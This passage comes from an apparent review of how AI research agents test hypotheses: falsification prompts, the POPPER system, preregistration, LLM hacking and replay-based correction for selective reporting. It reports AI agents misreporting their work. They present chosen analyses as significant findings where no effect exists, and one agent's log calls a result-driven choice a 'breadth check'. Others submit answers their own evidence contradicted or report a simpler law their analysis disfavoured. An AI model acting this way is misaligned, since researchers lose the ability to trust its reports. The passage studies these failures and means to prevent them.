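A prompt works only when someone includes it, and a user who expects confirmation has little reason to. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation, training one model to imitate another's output. They ran models through 1,600 practice games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and saved every turn in which the model chose a test, including turns from games it lost. They then trained models to produce the same turns, reasoning included, under the ordinary instructions. The 72,000 examples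 contained tests but no guesses, so the models were trained to explore rather than to give particular answers.

Qwen3-32B initially solved 41% of new games. It solved 61% with the prompt alone and 64% after training on its own prompted output. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own output, a gain that could just barely be due to chance, and to 59% after training on the larger model's output.

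The team next tested whether the habit carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which comes from developmental psychology, a player puts objects on a machine to work out which ones matter and what hidden rule turns it on, such as "only when both of these objects are on it". Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on this test from 57% to 77%, but using the prompt in the test itself worked better, at 86%. Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed.

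The pattern was reversed in competition mathematics, where the models had up to five more attempts at each problem after a wrong answer. Training raised the share of problems the 8B model eventually solved from 33% to 60% in one set and from 30% to 40% in another. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. Neither model clearly improved on both the Blicket test and the mathematics.

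The mathematics result is also less relevant to safety research than it looks, because the model received a message each time that its answer was wrong, and safety researchers get no such message. The Blicket test is closer to safety research, since the machine responds to tests and not to guesses. But in all these tasks the hypothesis is the model's own, and no user hopes that it is right. A model could learn to look for evidence against its own hypotheses and still test its user's less rigorously.

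### A separate refuter

The third approach gives the testing to agents that did not produce the hypothesis. The best-known example is POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built from several language-model agents and a statistical rule. It works in rounds:

1. A design agent derives something measurable from the hypothesis and states a null hypothesis for it. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the data tables but not the data, so it can't choose a test because it already knows the result.
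2. A relevance checker judges whether the test bears on the main hypothesis, and sends the design agent back if it doesn't.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds.
5. It declares the hypothesis supported if the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false-positive rate the user will accept. Otherwise it starts another round, until it reaches a maximum number of tests.

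An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a fair bet of one dollar against the null. If the null is true, nobody can expect to profit from such bets, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. Multiplying e-values corresponds to staking the whole payout on the next bet. If the null is true, the chance that the running total ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the betting goes on. POPPER uses the conversion

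$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

which becomes $e=1/(2\sqrt{p})$ when *κ* is one half.

Huang and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The first test, on physical interactions between proteins, had a p-value of 1.0 and so an e-value of 0.5. The second, on whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes, had a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.33. The running total was then

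$$0.5\times 5.33\approx 2.67$$

The third test produced no p-value, and the later total implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the total to 30.78. The threshold is 10 when *α* is 0.1, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

This method addresses two problems that make an agent's results hard to judge. The agent can stop testing at any point without raising the error rate, which is not true with the simple severity formula. Disappointing tests also count, because each one lowers the total. The guarantee on the error rate fails only if the agent omits tests or reports incorrect p-values.

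To measure false positives, the team shuffled the columns of their datasets to make null data. With a target rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses on three benchmarks. Combining the p-values by Fisher's method, a standard technique, gave false positive rates of 17% to 31%. POPPER also detected about 60% of the real effects. On one benchmark it performed about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and it was almost ten times as fast.

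These rates depend heavily on the agents. Without the relevance checker, the false positive rate reached 34% on one benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, it reached 78%. Huang and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures was a misinterpreted p-value, at 36%, and that in another 17% the test did not follow from the hypothesis. The execution agent also looks at the data before it chooses a statistical method. If it tried several methods and kept the lowest p-value, the error guarantee would no longer hold.

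Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the user's. In the deception example, the null hypothesis is that training makes no difference. The fall from 30% to 22% had a p-value of about 0.005, which converts to an e-value of about 7. The e-values of two such results multiply to about 50, well past the threshold. POPPER would then accept the claim about honesty even if the method had only made the model vaguer, because that is also a difference. To test the user's claim, the researcher would have to use "the model has only become vaguer" as the null hypothesis and look for results that would be improbable if it were true.

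Fa and Culjak raise the related objection that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing data. In one of its false positives, the agent treated a genetic association as evidence of regulation that did not exist. Tests on shuffled data are poorly suited to finding this kind of mistake, because shuffling removes misleading associations along with meaningful ones. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that distinguish between explanations. Safety researchers are well placed to do this, since testing new prompts costs far less than recruiting new patients.

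### Critics that attack the favourite

Some later systems aim the criticism at the favoured hypothesis. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a loop in which agents build models of human behaviour and a critic agent looks for ways the current best model fails. The critic invents statistics that might reveal a mismatch, calculates each one on the human data and on many datasets simulated from the model, and reports those that differ significantly between the two. It is not allowed to propose a replacement model. Its reports give the agents specific faults to fix in the next round of models.

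This comes closer to a severe test of the favoured hypothesis, but it requires a hypothesis precise enough to simulate. "Our method reduces deception" is too vague to simulate. "Our method halves the rate of lies on prompts that invite them and leaves answers to plain questions unchanged" is much closer to being precise enough, and a critic could check both claims. Like an agent looking for support, a critic must also correct for the number of statistics it tries.

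An assistant that seeks refutation can also succeed too easily. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to make defensible choices, and both produced the evidence they were asked for. The first found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

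These conclusions are compatible, though Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting. In the first agent's units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent chose an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect that small, so it did not refute the finding. An assistant told to refute its user's claim could do this routinely, and a researcher who asked for a refutation might mistake the result for one.

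Refuting a hypothesis doesn't supply a better one, either. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed agents in an invented world and taught them a theory that was exactly right in the practice cases but failed later. According to the theory, every visible object was a separate individual, but in fact several objects could be one hidden individual appearing as each in turn. The team tested add-ons including a falsification procedure based on POPPER, which keeps a list of rival explanations and screens each proposed test by checking which of them it could refute.

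In the setup without add-ons, 11 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave up the theory's central assumption in an average of 46% of runs when they had to work out the alternative themselves. None proposed the hidden individuals.

### Evidence that agents seldom revise

The main challenge to relying on better prompts and procedures is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required hypotheses, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding reagents and watching what happened. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that formats its instructions,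 runs its tools and returns the results.

To study the reasoning, the team turned a sample of transcripts into diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement (an interpretation of evidence), update or commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows between steps that depended on each other, and supported each label and arrow with a quotation. Three experts checked 25 transcripts and agreed with about 96% of the labels and arrows. Faults in reasoning appear as gaps in these diagrams. For example, if no arrow leads out of a piece of evidence, the agent never used it.

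Agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7%. In one run, Claude was working out the structure of a molecule and simulated the spectrum of its candidate. It saw that the simulated spectrum did not match the measured one and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

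The headline figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. A transcript counts towards the 68% if the agent left even one piece of evidence unused, and the labelling instructions treated every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. The rate was higher on routine procedures (82%) than on tasks that required hypotheses (60%). It was also higher for Claude (81%), the best performer, than for GPT-OSS (35%). Claude made the most tool calls, so it had the most output to leave unused.

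The 26% figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The results for each model are more informative. Claude revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of transcripts, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS, and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. So the strongest model revised its beliefs more often than it left contradictions unresolved, but a researcher could not rely on it to revise them.

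Ríos-García and colleagues also measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions and fitted a statistical model to find what determines success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. In another experiment, they started agents partway through earlier runs. On the tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly all of a successful run. Starting from most of a failed run cut success to 12% or less, which suggests that agents rarely escape a mistaken line of reasoning. The team concludes that better scaffolds cannot fix these faults and that developers will have to train models on the reasoning itself.

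### Whether the two studies conflict

Jhaveri and colleagues gained 14 percentage points by changing a prompt, while Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model, its scaffold, hardly matters. But the two scaffolds in the second study differ mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls. Neither tells the agent to look for refutations, and the study left out teams of specialists and debates between agents. The scaffolds differ too little to explain much variance, so the 1.5% they explain is not an estimate of what Dual-Goal or POPPER would achieve. The inherited runs changed the agent's context far more, but they supplied another run's steps rather than a method for testing hypotheses.

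Success in the number game also depended more on the model than on the prompt. A rough calculation from the success rates of the six reasoning models under the three prompts attributes 78% of the variance to differences between models and 18% to differences between prompts. Prompts helped least when the model could not reason before answering. The distillation experiment trained models on how to choose tests rather than on the right answers, which is a small version of what Ríos-García and colleagues recommend. Together, the studies support training as the more durable fix, and a prompt as a useful addition for a model that already reasons well.

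The gains are much less certain to carry over to real research. In the number game, the model can test freely, the feedback is always correct, and the model has just written down the guess that the feedback might contradict. In the chemistry tasks, the sample runs out, and an agent can blame a mismatch on the simulation. Safety research is more like the chemistry tasks, since an agent can always blame an unwelcome result on a bad prompt or an unreliable grader. Neither team tried a refutation prompt under those conditions.

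Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Newer agents still don't revise reliably, as Li and colleagues' invented world shows. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code data from simulated worlds where a familiar physical law was slightly wrong. Only 22 of 60 planned trials had produced graded results, too few to estimate rates. In one run, where gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3, the agent noticed that the orbits slowly rotated, rejected Newton's exponent of 2, and arrived at 2.30. In another, with unusual air resistance, the agent's own analysis favoured an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It still reported the familiar linear law because that was simpler, and the law predicted new data well enough to pass the test.

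## The view that the analysis should be fixed in advance

Chauhan's agent found the better law in its own analysis but reported the familiar one. Training might eventually correct this, but a researcher can also take the decision away from the agent. An assistant's leanings affect a result only through choices that are still open when the assistant can see what result each would give. If the researcher makes those choices beforehand and ordinary code carries them out, the assistant's leanings can't affect the result.

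*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for brain-imaging research. A language model turns a question, such as whether part of the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, into a plan. The plan lists the expected effect and its direction, the datasets, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests and the pass marks. Before reading any outcome data, the software locks the plan and computes a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies up to five checks. The result must remain significant after correction for every test tried, account for every measured confounder (such as the scanner used), come from a large enough sample, hold in at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses, and appear again in a second dataset.

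The team compared the locked system with four other ways of deciding what to report, including a single language-model judge and a panel of three language-model critics. On 150 claims with a planted flaw, these four accepted 23% to 38%, while the locked system accepted at most 3%. Most of the errors came from studies that had scanned patients and healthy people largely at different sites, so differences between scanners looked like differences between brains. The language models accepted most of these claims even though they could see the link between site and diagnosis.

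This comparison favors the locked system, because the planted flaws break the same rules that its checks enforce. A fairer test used 70 claims whose support in the published literature was known. With all five checks on, the system accepted 41% of the supported claims, as did the single judge. The system accepted 2 of the 19 unsupported claims and the judge accepted 4, a small difference. The system withheld more than half of the supported claims, though 87% of those it withheld failed to replicate in the second dataset.

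### The choices open in a safety experiment

Brain-imaging researchers analyse scans that already exist. Safety researchers usually create their data as well, which gives an assistant more to choose from:

- **Seeds.** A seed sets the random numbers used in training, and the same recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different model.
- **Checkpoints.** Training saves a series of copies of the model, and the rate of lying may go up and down between them.
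- **Prompt wording and format.** Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. The scoring method changed along with the format.
- **The scoring model and its instructions.** *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one scoring model 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers shifted by up to 24 points.
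- **The metric.** The outcome could be the share of lies, an average rating or the worst result on any topic. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based score would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.
- **Exclusions and tuning of the baseline.** As in the deception request, someone has to decide which replies drop out and how hard to tune the old method.

An experiment with three seeds, four checkpoints, five wordings, three scoring models, two metrics, two exclusion rules and three levels of tuning can be run in 2,160 versions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number just seen. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness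 check.

### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to false conclusions. They define LLM hacking as reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the researcher set up the large language model (LLM), whether or not anyone intended it. They studied text annotation, in which a model labels texts and a statistical test then compares the labels between groups. For example, a model might label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the test would show whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

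One study repeated 37 annotation tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave. The overall risk figure, which averages the error rate where the human labels show a significant difference and the error rate where they don't, was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of the hypotheses where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

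The 94% is less surprising than it sounds, because with 90 independent tries and the usual 5% false-positive rate, 99% of true null hypotheses would yield at least one significant result. The average false-positive rate, which was between 26% and 33% for every model, is more worrying. It was the same for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion. The main advantage of larger models was that they missed fewer real differences. Some of the "false positives" may be real effects that narrowly missed significance with the human labels, since errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old by now.

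Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, a setup with 93% accuracy still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors matter when they affect one group more than the other.

### When one model scores another's honesty

Deception experiments often depend on the same kind of annotation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rate replies for deception from 1 to 10, where replies that are "truthful but selectively worded or evasive" get low to middling scores. The paper compares replies from before and after training, and training may change their style as well as their honesty.

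Suppose the model lies on 30% of prompts both before and after training, but its lies become vaguer. If the scoring model misses a tenth of the plain lies and a third of the vague ones, the measured rate falls from 27% to 20%. The method would appear to reduce deception by 7 percentage points when it had not reduced it at all. The scoring model would score about 97% of replies correctly before training and 90% after, so its average accuracy would look fine. Collecting more replies would only make the false result more statistically significant.

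Current scoring models are better than those Baumann and colleagues tested. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that ten reasoning models averaged 96.5% accuracy at marking answers right or wrong, though the choice of model was still the largest source of variation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) re-scored its transcripts with other models. The main comparisons always kept their direction, but weaker scoring models shifted the measured levels substantially. A large difference in deception will therefore probably hold under a different scoring model, but a difference of 8 points may not.

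Fixing the scoring model in advance stops the assistant from trying five scoring models and keeping the one whose bias favors the user's hypothesis, but it does not remove the chosen model's bias. To detect that bias, people have to label a sample of replies from both groups.

### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works in a clinical trial because the researchers commit to a plan before any patient has taken the drug. But a language model can answer a thousand prompts in minutes, so a researcher can run the whole experiment, adjust it until it works, and register the version that worked the same afternoon. An agent could also run pilots without the researcher knowing. Vaccaro's template asks for the number of prompts and models tried during development, which helps only if the answer is complete.

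Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that does not exist yet:

1. The researchers develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They register the final version, together with a rule precise enough for an outsider to tell which future models qualify.
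3. They wait for a developer to release the first qualifying model.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model and report the result. If too many of its replies are unusable, by a limit set in the plan, they move on to the next one.

To test this, the team chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, was written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which is the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations, some with leading hints, on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

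On the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diary task. The team also followed its own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok. When the team built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the same model did when rerun. The median wait for a new model from a randomly chosen starting date was about ten days.

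In the published results, 24% of configurations crossed the threshold on the diary task. Of those that had crossed on one model, 27% crossed again on the next, so a hack gave almost no advantage once the model changed. The protocol is meant to achieve this, but the result also suggests that most of these hacks were luck, since random guessing on 100 pairs would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. On the review task, 12% of configurations crossed the threshold overall, while 26% of hacks carried over to the next model. Asking for ten reviews at once produced false positives on three successive models, so waiting for a new model offers less protection against a weakness that many models share.

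The tests covered only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each. The protocol also doesn't suit every safety question. A company that wants to know whether its current model lies can't find out by testing the next one. A team with a new training method needs access to the next model's weights, which many developers don't release. The team could instead register the plan and then train a new model with a seed nobody has tried. If the method fails on a new model, the original finding may have been false, or the method may work only on some models.

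### A sample plan

Here is a short plan for an agent that will test whether a training method reduces deception. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | On prompts that invite lies, the method reduces outright lies by more than 3 percentage points, and not by making the model vaguer. |
| Comparison | The same starting model, trained equally long on neutral conversations. Each version gets 20 tuning runs. |
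| Held-out prompts | 1,000 prompts that invite lies and 1,000 plain questions. A colleague writes them and gives the agent access only after locking the plan. The agent uses them once. |
| Training runs | Three new runs of each version, with seeds 11, 12 and 13. The agent tests the last checkpoint of each and reports all of them. |
| Scoring | One named model version with fixed instructions. People who don't know which version wrote a reply also label 200 replies from each. |
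| Decision rule | The result supports the hypothesis if the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval for the average reduction in lies is above 3 points, and the upper end of the interval for any fall in direct, correct answers to plain questions is below 5 points. |
| Result that counts against it | The upper end of the interval for the reduction is below 3 points, or the lower end of the interval for the fall in direct answers is above 5 points. Anything else is inconclusive. |
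| Permitted deviations | Retry a failed call once, then drop that prompt for both versions. Report "inconclusive" if more than 5% of prompts drop out, or if the scoring model's error rate differs by more than 5 points between versions. |
| Exploration | The agent may try anything on a separate set of development prompts. It keeps a count of its analyses and labels the results "exploratory". A result that involves any other deviation also belongs here. |

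If the comparison model lies on 30% of the prompts, the observed reduction has to be at least about 6.2 percentage points to meet the first part of the decision rule. Ignoring differences between training runs, a method that truly reduces lying by 8 percentage points would meet that part of the rule about 82% of the time. If an agent cut the number of prompts to 400 to save money, the same method would meet it only about half the time.

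The researcher should write the decision rule, because *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* found that agents often omit one from their own plans. The permitted deviations have fixed triggers because, as Rubin argues, open-ended deviations leave the error rate unknown. Someone also has to check that the preregistration is enforced. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes software written to enforce its preregistration automatically, but nobody had connected the software to the project, and there was no evidence that it had ever run.

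### Exploration and confirmation

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, object that a complete plan removes the flexibility that makes coding agents useful. A good analyst looks at the data, notices something odd and changes the analysis, and researchers use agents partly because they can do this quickly. They add that setting aside part of the data for a final test is also restrictive.

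Holding back data for a final test is a serious problem for an economist with one dataset, because those data can't be used for exploration. Safety researchers can usually make more data. Writing another thousand prompts takes little effort, so an agent can explore freely on one set, turn its best idea into a plan, and test the plan on prompts it has never seen. These have to be new prompts, not reworded copies. If the plan fails and the agent revises it, the next test needs another new set, because the agent has learned from the previous one.

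Wei and colleagues tried something similar with 215 claims that their system had withheld. GPT-5.5 saw which checks each claim had failed and proposed revised analyses, but it could not change the question or loosen the pass marks. Seventy revisions passed every check on the data used for the search. The team then tested some of these on untouched data, and only 17% passed again. The untouched data were a hard test even for claims that had passed at the first attempt, only 25% of which passed again, so exploration alone doesn't explain the revisions' low pass rate.

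A plan can also let the agent make choices during the analysis, as long as the agent can't see the outcome. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which re-examined 324 papers, the agents that rebuilt the datasets were not allowed to estimate the effect under study. Another agent then fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran one. Similarly, an agent working on a deception experiment could debug its code with the labels "trained" and "untrained" hidden. It couldn't tell whether the method appeared to fail, so it would have no reason to look harder for errors in that case.

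Vaccaro suggests writing some of the flexibility into the plan. For example, the plan can specify how to make the task easier if a pilot shows that it is too hard. Researchers can still publish unexpected findings as exploratory results and then confirm them in a new preregistered study.

### Preregistration in practice

Few researchers in the field fix their analysis in advance. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require preregistration, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists preregistering the main comparison and disclosing every test among the steps these systems most often omit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes requiring such systems to record each hypothesis in a machine-readable registry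 before testing it.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a safety paper on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, began with an unregistered exploratory study and then registered three more on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, lists its registered analyses alongside every recorded deviation, and reports that one plan contained a formula with the wrong sign. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) discloses a change to its plan, made after the results of three runs had been seen, so that a pilot would count as the first run.

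All of these used ordinary preregistration. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before any results exist, and the authors later report how they carried it out, as *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) explains. This format also helps keep studies from going unpublished because their results were disappointing, which preregistration alone does not prevent. Machine-learning researchers tried it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020.

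Gringras's own study is the most detailed example from safety research. It tested whether scaffolds change the safety scores of six models, using 60,112 scored answers. Under its plan, any change within 2 points counted as practically zero. Two of the three scaffolds lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant in such a large sample but well within that margin. Without the margin, an assistant could have reported either "a significant decline" or "no meaningful effect", whichever its user expected.

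The plan also contained a mistake that fixing it in advance could not have caught. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison unrelated to safety.

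## The view that agents should be rerun to measure their selection

Fixing a plan in advance also keeps its author's mistakes in place, as Gringras found with the sycophancy questions. Gunsilius and colleagues would instead let the agent explore freely and then measure its selection, meaning how much its choice of which analysis to report depended on the results. Researchers can't measure this directly in a human analyst, who can't forget a dataset and start again, but they can reset an agent to its state before it saw the data and rerun it with the same instructions and a slightly different dataset. If the agent tends to choose an analysis only when that analysis looks good, a few hundred of these reruns, called replays, will reveal it.

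### Significant findings where no effect exists

To find out how much selection there was to correct, the team simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The team asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. The prompt invited the agents to explore the data but also told them to discuss the exploratory nature of their findings.

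| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Share of those whose opening says the finding fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% |

A single test chosen in advance would have come out significant 5% of the time. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, not from flaws in the individual analyses. When the team took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effects, the programs gave significant results in only 4% to 6% of cases.

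The two Claude models look better in the second column than in the first. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of their reports would mislead someone who read only the opening, compared with nearly three-quarters of GPT-6.1-Sol's and almost all of GPT-6-Luna's.

### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

The standard remedy for running many tests is to correct for their number. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Three of the agents applied such a correction to all or nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna applied one to 58%. But they always returned the uncorrected p-value for the main finding, and at most a quarter of the openings mentioned the corrected one.

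The agents also count only the tests they ran, so better reporting wouldn't solve the problem. A Bonferroni correction is valid only if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data, and the list has to include every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had looked different. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the team replayed it on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. At least a quarter of the replays reported an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays produced 129 different analyses in all, and correcting for only 38 would have raised the p-value to 1.

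These corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme worked, GPT-6.1-Sol's own corrections kept 30 of the effects, while a correction based on how the agent actually selected kept 39.

### The replay procedure

The method of Gunsilius and colleagues estimates that selection directly:

1. The agent explores the full dataset, chooses an analysis and saves it as a program. A fixed prompt then asks it to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it used.
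2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the size of the full dataset, and runs the saved program on each. This costs almost nothing.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable group, the program gives a p-value at least as small as the original one. The rest are unfavourable.
4. The researcher replays the agent on a few hundred subsamples from the two groups. Each replay starts from scratch with the original instructions and ends with the agent stating which analysis it chose.
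5. The agent then reads the original description and judges whether its own choice was the same.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation differed from the one in the data file and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the team changed the documentation to match. The team also avoided the standard bootstrap, a resampling method that draws some records more than once, because an agent might react to the duplicates.

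### Deriving the correction

Call the chosen analysis *q*, its p-value *p*<sub>q</sub>, and the value it gave on the full data *u*. If the null hypothesis is true and someone had fixed *q* in advance, a p-value of *u* or less would occur with probability *u*. But the agent reports *q* only on some datasets, so the relevant figure is how often such a small p-value occurs among those. By Bayes' rule,

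$$P(p_q\le u\mid \text{chooses } q)=P(p_q\le u)\,\frac{P(\text{chooses } q\mid p_q\le u)}{P(\text{chooses } q)}=u\,\lambda$$

The selection multiplier *λ* is the rate at which the agent chooses *q* on favourable data, divided by its overall rate of choosing *q*. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times *λ*. If the result doesn't influence the choice, *λ* is 1 and the p-value doesn't change.

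The overall rate needs some care, because the researcher deliberately replays the agent on far more favourable subsamples than would occur by chance. Under the null hypothesis, only a share *u* of datasets would be favourable. With *a*₁ for the rate of reselection in the favourable group and *a*₀ for the rate in the other,

$$\lambda=\frac{a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}$$

In the team's study of immigration and support for welfare, the agent reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%), so

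$$\lambda=\frac{0.158}{0.0123\times 0.158+0.9877\times 0.064}\approx 2.42$$

The corrected p-value is 2.42 × 0.0123, or about 0.03. Simply pooling the 1,000 replays would have given a multiplier of only 1.4.

The formula matches the severity calculation for unreported tries. For an agent that always reports the best of 12 independent tests, the multiplier is close to 12 when *u* is small. In the earlier deception example, the corrected p-value would be about 0.06, which is one minus the severity of 0.94. Replay allows this correction without anyone needing to know that there were 12 tests.

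### Tests with a known answer

Gunsilius and colleagues first replaced the agent with a simple rule that picks the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. They could calculate the right correction for this rule exactly. With 100 replays in each group, the estimated correction led to the same decision as the exact one in 98% of 400 datasets.

Another test more closely resembles an assistant confirming its user's hypothesis. The team told GPT-6-Luna to report a particular analysis of the immigration data if it gave a significant negative result, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative, as an analyst might for a client who wants a negative answer. The agent chose the same analysis in 198 of 200 favourable replays but 9 of 200 unfavourable ones, which gave a multiplier of about 14. This raised the original p-value of 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact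 value of 0.35.

The correction also worked when the agent was free to choose. It cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% on the imaginary employment trials. The team then took real data from three published studies and shuffled or invented the treatment so that no effect could exist. The correction cut the rate on these data from 97% to 5.9%.

Part of this success is automatic. In the employment trials, the agent returned to its original analysis in only 10% of favourable replays and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. In 19 of 99 trials, no replay matched the original at all. The method then counts the finding as not significant, which keeps false findings rare even if the estimates are poor. The trials with a real effect on employment are a better test, because there an overcautious method would miss it:

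| True rise in employment | Test of employment fixed in advance | Agent's own p-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 79% | 100% | 49% |
| 9.6 points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

*Share of trials with a significant result.*

The correction therefore keeps much of the real signal, but a researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do better to preregister it. With the smaller effect, letting the agent choose the outcome reduced power by 30 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors preregistration, since a researcher who preregistered the wrong outcome would have found nothing.

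### Immigration and the minimum wage

For the immigration study, the team posed as a researcher whose organisation works with groups that favour more open immigration. They asked GPT-6-Luna for a brief on whether immigration erodes support for welfare, leading with "the most compelling finding". The data covered 154,921 survey respondents in 46 countries.

The agent ran the same regression on six questions about welfare. It chose the one on support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate", and reported that a 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale. In its log, the agent described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the multiplier of 2.42 suggests the decision was result-driven. The finding remained significant after the correction, since even the upper bound for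 the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

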